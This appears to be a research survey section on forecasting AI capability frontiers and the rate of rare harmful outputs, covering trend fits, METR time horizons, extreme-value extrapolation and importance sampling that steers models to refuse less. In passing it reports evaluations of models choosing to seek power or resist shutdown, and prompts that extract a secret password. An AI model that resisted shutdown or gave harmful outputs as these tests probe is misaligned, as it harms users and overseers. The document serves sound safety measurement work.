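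When six systems' scores on MMLU are compared with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope depends heavily on the scale. It is 0.976 in logits (0.793 to 1.159), 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. The logit slope looks like a clean shift, but with six systems the analysis could reliably detect only a distortion of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 shared systems for this pair of tests and 31 for the two METR versions. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer choices, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

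Costa's audit also weakens the case for using training computation as a covariate, as flood researchers use mean sea level. Only seven of his 62 systems have both a published estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models mostly do not disclose training computation, and no open-weight system in the sample had a METR time horizon. The sample is selected rather than complete, but data are missing most often for recent closed models, which set most records.

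### Records on a new or corrected test

The first result on a new benchmark is automatically a record, so frequent replacement produces more records even if models don't improve. If a new test replaces the old one after every 20 entries, 100 entries from an unchanging distribution set 18 records on average, compared with 5.2 on a single test. A record on a new benchmark is little evidence of progress unless someone has also run the previous leaders on it.

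Correcting a benchmark creates a different problem. Models gained 7 to 10 points from the revision of HLE, equal to two or three months of progress at the test's average pace. A model tested on the corrected version could therefore appear to beat a better one tested on the original. Evaluators can prevent this by rescoring the old models, as Epoch AI said it would do for FrontierMath. Rescoring may also show that a model credited with an earlier record had not beaten the models before it.

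On a linked scale, every record is an estimate that can change when new scores arrive. The running maximum can even fall, which is impossible on a fixed test. A forecast of the next record can therefore be scored fairly only if the forecaster states in advance which version of the scale to use.

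## Forecasts from trends in the best models and from high quantiles

Most published forecasts of the AI frontier fit a straight line to the models that were the best when they came out, then extend it. This works reasonably well over a few months. The large errors have come when the slope changed, because a straight line has a constant slope. Zhang and colleagues forecast a high quantile instead of the best result. Their estimate is steadier, but it leaves out the most capable systems, which matter most for some risks.

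### How to fit a frontier trend

The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep only the models on the frontier. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) count a model as on the frontier by date if no earlier model scored higher, and as on the frontier by training computation if no model with less computation scored higher.
2. Transform the scores so that steady progress gives a straight line. Forecasters often use the logit for percentages and the logarithm for time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which already puts many benchmarks on one scale, needs no transformation.
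3. Fit the line T(y) = a + bx by least squares, where y is the score, T is the transformation, and x is the date or the logarithm of training computation.

For time horizons, the slope gives a doubling time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. That is 1.08 doublings in 3.6 months, or one doubling every 3.3 months. A real fit uses all the frontier models, because two points are far too noisy.

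The line reaches a target score y* at x* = (T(y*) − a)/b. Because the formula divides by the slope, errors in the date are lopsided. If the estimated slope puts a target two years away, a slope one-third higher makes the date six months earlier, while a slope one-third lower makes it a year later.

A line through the records is also usually slightly above the frontier, because the frontier stays flat between records while the line keeps rising. In Epoch AI's list, models that took the lead after GPT-4 kept it for 52 days on average, and on a typical day the latest record was about a month old. At the current pace of 14 points a year, that puts the frontier about 1.2 points below the line.

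### Six methods and their backtest

Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from either a model's release date or its training computation. They either predicted the score directly with an S-curve, or first predicted a measure of general capability and then converted it into a score. This measure was either the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which works like a chess rating, or the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component).

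The first step of the two-step methods fitted a line for general capability to frontier models only, while the second fitted an S-curve from capability to score using all models. Including all models gives the second step much more data, but assumes that the relationship between general capability and benchmark scores is the same for frontier models as for weaker ones.

The table gives the typical error on frontier models in the backtest described in the first section, in percentage points:

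| Intermediate measure | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The Chatbot Arena rating improved the forecasts from dates but made the forecasts from computation much worse. Part of this pattern may be noise because there were so few frontier models. Also, some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

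Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings for their real forecasts. This was the second-best method, but nearly every public frontier model has a rating, while many lack the full set of benchmark scores. However, the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other models on the leaderboard.

### Dated forecasts and what happened

The forecasts, made in early 2025, covered three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests machine learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench represents the level of human experts.

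Scores on such tests depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best ones, though they had no results with optimised scaffolds for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | Target | Forecast date for the target (95% interval) |
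|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | 1 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The forecast dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best scaffolds. With simple scaffolds, the dates were January 2028 for SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 for Cybench.

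On SWE-bench Verified, the top score on the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed in February 2026 was 79.2%, about 8 points below the forecast for January. That is close to the typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. The actual error may have been smaller, because the leaderboard leaves out results that nobody submitted. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for reasoning models.

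The test's ceiling probably contributed to the miss. The forecast assumed that scores could approach 100%, but the top ten entries in Liu and colleagues' data all failed the same 51 tasks. A system that solved every task any of the ten had solved would have scored 89.8%, just short of the 90% target.

The evidence on the other two forecasts is indirect. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed far above the earlier trend in AISI's cyberattack tests in spring 2026, which suggests that the Cybench forecast was too slow. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so the December date for expert level on RE-Bench was probably about right or slightly late. But the RE-Bench forecast would have been hard to refute because its interval covered almost eight years.

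### The slope has changed

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies them by 3.3 each year. *BRIDGE* found a doubling time of about six months with its own method. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it would have reached about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 47 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the original seven-month trend was clearly too slow.

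Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to explain the growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

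The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar change. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The reasoning line also started almost 5 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The old line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, while the best model by then scored 162.5. The size of this error depends on the data. Ho and colleagues' line would have been only slightly too low a year later if it had been fitted in September 2024 to a different set of models.

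The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and progress on time horizons by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out between those dates, in September 2024.

To test whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and scored their predictions up to six months ahead. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models did best on the index, on time horizons and on a set of mathematics tests. A single line did best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. These fields are convenient for training because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

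This comparison favours the two-line model, because Epoch AI chose the split knowing that reasoning models had made a difference. Six of the eight curves also had to be straight or accelerating, so they could not have fitted a slowdown.

A second acceleration may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put its central estimate of the pace of capabilities progress at about twice that between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

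Public data give some support for a recent speedup. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 points a year from then to June 2026. But the company had set no further record by mid-August, and counting those extra weeks lowers its recent pace to 18 points a year. Counting them also lowers the whole field's pace since October 2025 to 14 points a year, no faster than before.

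### Would a record model have predicted the change?

Nothing in the record models from the earlier sections would have produced this change. The drift model assumes a constant drift. A search model with an exponential tail could reproduce the new slope only if the number of attempts suddenly grew faster, for example by going from doubling every year to growing fivefold every year.

A model of record sizes does better on the initial jump. The four latest records on Epoch AI's index before September 2024 typically added 1.1 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, added 6.6. Given the spread Erdil and Sevilla estimated for benchmark records, an improvement that large relative to the median has about a 5% chance, which is unusual but not shocking.

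The model assumes that the gains from new records shrink as records accumulate, so it would not have predicted that the typical record after o1-mini would add about 2.2 points, twice as much as before.

Record theory mainly concerns how often records are broken, and that frequency barely changed. From the end of GPT-4's long lead in February 2024 until o1-mini, the best score rose every 49 days on average, and after o1-mini it rose every 53 days. The frontier rose more than twice as fast after o1-mini, but a forecaster who only counted records would have missed the change.

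Trend forecasters could have detected the change fairly soon. The score of o1-mini was still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the old trend, but the next record, o1 in December 2024, was more than three points above it. (Epoch AI calculated that interval later. At the time, forecasters had fewer models to fit and would have had a wider one.)

Forecasters could also try to predict changes in the trend's slope by treating them as random events with a constant average rate. But Epoch AI's frontier data contain only one clear change in 3.4 years, so a 95% interval for the rate runs from one change every seven months to less than one a century. The next change could make a forecast badly wrong, and the history of the frontier is almost no help in predicting when it will come.

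### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data did not establish exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the same 15 frontier models that METR had used:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, after which growth slows, came out as 6 June 2025, already in the past. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

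The comparison is not quite fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the latest models largely determine the fit, because the horizon of an early model such as GPT-2 is smaller than a typical error for GPT-5. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured both curves' errors on the data used for fitting.

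METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. An S-curve looks like an exponential before growth slows, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A logistic curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling lies exactly that fraction below the exponential it started on. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is only 10%, much less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon. A forecaster therefore usually cannot estimate the ceiling until the curve is close to it.

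Later data contradict this S-curve. After its inflection, such a curve is always above half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve through that point has a ceiling below 4 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR published that result seven weeks before the paper appeared. By April 2026, METR's longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

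Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two factors:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning factors each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning factor applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

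Both projections were already too low before they diverged. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about five hours by April 2026, less than a third of what METR measured. Kinniment and colleagues' results from November also don't show the predicted levelling off, although a slowdown that began in the summer could still be hard to see.

The argument behind the model has held up better than its forecast. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last one levels off. In their simplified version, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. Sustained exponential growth therefore depends on new breakthroughs replacing old ones, and anyone who extrapolates METR's trend implicitly assumes that they will keep coming. Ge and colleagues describe continued exponential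 growth as plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

### Forecasting the 98th percentile

Zhang and colleagues asked what score a developer can reasonably expect from a given amount of computation for initial training, after further training with current methods. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of computation, using about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 more that they tested themselves.

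An ordinary least-squares line would run through the middle of the scores. To find a high quantile, they used the pinball loss instead. If a model's score is r above the line, the loss is

max(τr, (τ − 1)r), with τ = 0.98.

A model 10 points above the line adds 9.8 to the loss, while a model 10 points below adds only 0.2. Raising the line slightly reduces the loss from every model above it and increases the loss from every model below it. The two effects balance when 2% of the models are above the line, so the minimum is at the 98th percentile. (In practice Zhang and colleagues smoothed the corner in this function to make the fitting easier.)

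Their curve for the 98th percentile is

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz),

where z is the logarithm of training computation, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. They require β to be zero or more, so that extra computation never lowers the prediction. For a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

They divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The share of models below the curve was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the six benchmarks. A more flexible curve was off by 2.4 points, and a constant that ignored computation was off by 3.6.

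The error stayed within two points on four of the six benchmarks (see the first section), but that is a wide margin when the target is 2%. A line far too high, with no models scoring above it, would still be within the margin, and so would a line with 4% of models above it, twice the intended share. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the pinball loss on the later models, which increases if the line is too high.

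The steps between periods were also short, since the last three periods covered only three months each. Over a longer time, results changed even on the steadier benchmarks. In a separate model based on size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, this estimate rose from 15% at the start of their data to 52% in early 2026. Developers may have trained the newer models on more data, and therefore with more computation, so the rise does not show that the curve for a fixed amount of computation moved as far.

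The change was much larger in mathematics, where the 98th percentile for models of the same size rose from 3% to 94%. The latest models above the earlier line were mainly those with the most computation, so a forecast based only on computation would have been too low. The quantile method is less sensitive to flukes than a trend through the best models, but just as vulnerable to a new training method.

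### Four arguments against fitting maxima

Zhang and colleagues' first objection, also discussed in the first section, is that the best score depends on how many models there are. Some levels of computation have hundreds of models and others only a few, so a curve through the best score at each level partly reflects the number of models at that level.

They also argue that a quantile forecast is easier to test than a curve drawn through maxima. This is a good objection to a trend line alone, but a forecaster can add a probability distribution. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the next record model can be tested in the same way as a quantile forecast, because about nine in ten new records should fall inside them. Extreme value models also give probabilities for the maximum.

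The third argument is that outliers can distort a maximum more than a high quantile. The suspicious model from the first section, based on Llama-3.2-1B, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues reason that several teams usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike may come from test questions in the training data. That one model would set the maximum but would hardly move the 98th percentile, provided there were enough other models.

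Finally, they say that developers rarely care about the model that benefited most from luck out of all those ever trained. A high quantile is a better target to forecast when planning a budget.

The advantages shrink at the frontier, where models are scarce. With fewer than 50 models at one level of computation, the value that minimises the pinball loss for the 98th percentile is the highest score. A smooth curve can use scores from other levels, but near the top it extrapolates from smaller models. Computation figures are also missing for most recent closed models, as Costa found.

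### When one system is enough

Some risks depend on the best system, even if its developers were lucky. A model that can break into corporate networks is dangerous even if 98% of models with the same training budget cannot do so. Doubling the number of developers raises the chance that one of them will produce a dangerous system, so a forecast of these risks should include the effect of the number of attempts.

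Waiting for other teams to reproduce a result also takes time. On Epoch AI's index, no other company's model beat o1-mini until DeepSeek-R1, four months later. A forecaster who treated o1-mini as a possible fluke until then would have missed the start of the new trend. A safety team can instead test the outlier on new tasks, which would show much sooner whether the ability is real.

A quantile forecast can still help forecast the maximum. If the forecast of the 98th percentile is correct and models are independent, the chance that at least one of n new models exceeds it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 models and 95% for 150. A safety forecaster should therefore expect some model to exceed a level that a developer would consider ambitious. To estimate by how much, the forecaster could use the 98th percentile as the threshold for a generalised Pareto distribution. Even with 1,000 comparable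 models, only about 20 would be above that threshold, barely enough to fit the tail.

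## Extrapolating rare behaviour of a single model from many samples

The shortage of frontier models matters much less for questions about a single model. A developer can get close to i.i.d. results by sending one fixed model thousands of queries from the same source. Extreme value theory is designed to estimate from such a sample how bad the worst result would be among millions. Researchers can check the method on a smaller scale by using 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, then running all 90,000.

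### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that larger scale from small tests. They measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether each response showed the behaviour, so if none of 1,000 responses did, there is nothing to extrapolate. Queries with p of one in a million and one in a hundred will both usually look safe in a single trial, even though the second is 10,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

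The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the level that a new query exceeds with probability S = i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

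Fitting a straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0). Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. This gives a p of 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000. With only ten scores, the slope has a standard error of roughly a third of its value, so the last figure could easily have come out as 0.5% or 4%.

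### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 items of dangerous chemical or biological information. The unwanted behaviour was usually one fixed sentence, because the model's probability of producing a given sentence can be calculated without sampling. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their line, which uses only the top ten scores ψ, with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

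| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p: average error (orders of magnitude) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set p: average error (orders of magnitude) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response: average error (orders of magnitude) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. Its errors at least tend to overestimate the risk, while the log-normal fit, which mostly reflects ordinary queries, would usually have led a developer to underestimate it.

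The last row of the table matters because small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

Two further tests were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for harmful content that would be useful. When no test query had a p above 50% but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions and multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, however, the two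 methods did about equally well.

### When deployment contains something the test lacks

These forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Replaying real conversations makes the test queries more representative, and OpenAI now does this with candidate models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this method. Replay doesn't help with very rare events, which may not occur in the replayed sample.

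Even when the distribution is the same, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. They show that the error of the Jones forecast has three main parts:

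- **Noise in the top scores.** With ten scores it pushes the forecast upwards on average, which helps explain why most of the original forecasts were too high.
- **Curvature of the tail.** The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, and too low if it is heavier.
- **Missing kinds of query.** These always make the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, the opposite of the bias that Jones and colleagues found. A developer therefore can't count on the method to overestimate the risk.

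They addressed this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the worst result in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They tested this on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret and a few rare prompts are much better than the rest at extracting it. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a navigation game, it fell by a factor of 14, about as much as it did from training the agent to play better.

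An accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard that stopped training from raising the risk scores, the forecast still improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have applied this training only to models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. It also works only for a model that a developer can retrain, so it can't make the capability frontier itself more predictable.

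### Measuring very small probabilities

The Jones forecast needs an accurate p for each query, which takes many samples to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a single response can miss. It tests five open models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses per request, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

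Another AI model judged the responses, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly called one safe response in 10,000 harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is usually more reliable than that, but part of the increase may still come from judging errors.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled responses from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful response by

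(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the version that produced it).

Suppose the original model gives harmful responses 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version gives them 10% of the time, and that each harmful response is a thousand times less likely under the original. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each is given a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. With 500 samples drawn directly from the original model, there would be about a 95% chance of finding no harmful response. In tests, the method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

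They also had an AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful responses more likely. The probability of such a response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test that uses only one wording of each request may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will see.

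Finally, they estimated the distribution of p from 30% of the reworded requests and used the exact formula for a maximum, F(x)^n, to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a method that needs only the responses. The method finds which prompts in a sample cause the worst responses, generates more prompts like them, and repeats. If a tenth of prompts pass one level, a tenth of those pass a second and a fifth of those pass a third, the probability of reaching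 the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The paper uses as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates varied greatly with the source of the prompts. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

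### Three false findings about the tail

The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate even with a fixed model and plenty of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether ξ could distinguish language models whose average toxicity and average toxicity in the worst tenth of responses were about the same. The study used four open models, up to 30,000 prompts per model, and a classifier that gives each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Before the main runs, Zhou set conditions for accepting a difference in ξ, including enough data, a good fit and similar results at nearby thresholds. These conditions ruled out three apparent findings.

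In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 values above the 95th percentile, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise the tail's shape parameter ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The fit passed a standard test, but the difference of 0.28 was only about one standard error from zero. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

Zhou gives a formula for the number of exceedances needed in each group to detect a true difference of Δ, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of success:

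n ≥ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

For a difference of 0.10 with ξ near 0, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as the tail. Under Zhou's stricter conditions, that many exceedances would be enough to detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. If ξ is 0.9, as in the pilot, the formula gives a minimum of more than 5,600 exceedances.

The second false finding was a heavy tail in all four models, which disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to logits:

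| Model | ξ, raw scores above the 95th percentile | ξ, logits above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.18 |

A score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but most of the scores were tiny, with an average of about 0.003, and for tiny scores the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. An exponential tail in logits with mean m therefore looks like a heavy tail with ξ = m in the raw scores, until they approach 1. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold on the raw scores to the 99th percentile changed the estimate of ξ from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of the remaining scores were close to the maximum.

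The third came from trying several thresholds. In logits, one pair of models differed by 0.139 at the 97th percentile and passed every check except stability. A researcher who reported only that threshold would have had a publishable result, but no pair passed at the other four.

Zhou found no reliable difference in ξ between any two models, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Only one pair was similar enough in other respects to compare, and its estimates differed by 0.095. The final comparison also set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's own rules require. The evidence that small samples are unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that the tails are alike.

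For forecasts of the frontier, the sample is too small to detect any but large differences in the tail shape ξ. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Even if all 30 counted as tail observations, comparing them with another 30 would reliably detect only a difference in ξ of about 0.7 or more. That is the difference between a clearly heavy tail (ξ = 0.35) and one with a firm upper limit (ξ = −0.35).

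Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by setting ξ to 0 instead of estimating it, which is reasonable when extrapolating a short way. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1.7%. If the true ξ were −0.2 or 0.2, the correct figure would be 0.4% or 9%, so the forecast would be off by a factor of about four or five. The assumption matters much more at billions of queries, which they suggest the method could reach with only slightly more extrapolation. For a billion queries, the forecast is 45% if ξ is 0, 2% if it is −0.2, and almost 100% if it is 0.2.

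### Many attempts at the same task

Repeated sampling also raises the chance of success at difficult tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers call the average of this over a set of tasks pass@k. It depends on how p varies between tasks as well as on its average. These two invented benchmarks look the same after one attempt:

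| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 10% | Half have p = 20%, half have p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

On the second benchmark, the model soon solves the easier half and then makes slow progress on the rest. Real benchmarks often have tasks whose p values are very small and vary widely. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of tasks near p = 0 follows a power law, proportional to p^(α−1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−α). With α = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

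Extending a curve from the first few attempts can therefore give a badly wrong forecast, because those attempts mostly show how the model does on easier tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, instead estimate how p is distributed across tasks. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, fit it to the number of successes on each task, and calculate pass@k from the result. They also spend more of the sampling budget on the hardest tasks, which determine pass@k at large k. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tested, when checked against 10,000 real attempts per task.

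The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. An agent that reads its error messages and changes its approach may do much better, while one that repeats the same mistake will do worse. Small samples also leave the forecast very uncertain. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, p could be anywhere from zero to 3%, and at 3% it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

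The number of attempts can change which model looks better. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, gave Gemini and Opus eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, but Opus succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks and Gemini on none. Gemini's two-task lead could easily be luck. The difference in reliability is stronger evidence of a real difference between the models, and it matters more to a bank, which needs the work done correctly every time.

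An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. AISI reported that in its recent tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the simulated network attack described in the first section. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. But 3 out of 10 is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%, so the chance over five attempts could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%.

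Records also depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of completing a task has a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. An evaluator who moves from ten attempts to 100 could report a first success without any improvement in the model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the number of attempts also changes the fitted trend relating success to training computation. A claim that a model can do something is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts it had, how many succeeded, and whether it could learn from earlier failures.

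## Predicting when a dangerous capability threshold is crossed

For a safety forecaster, the most important record is the one that first takes the frontier past a dangerous level. Let M(t) be the best capability that any system has reached by date t, and let L be a level fixed in advance. The threshold crossing is the first date T on which M(t) is at least L. Because a running maximum never falls, the crossing is still to come exactly when M(t) is below L:

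P(T > t) = P(M(t) < L)

Any probability forecast of the frontier therefore also gives a forecast of the crossing date, provided the threshold L is specified. AI developers have mostly defined their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so it is hard to date a crossing or score a forecast of one.

### How developers define the levels

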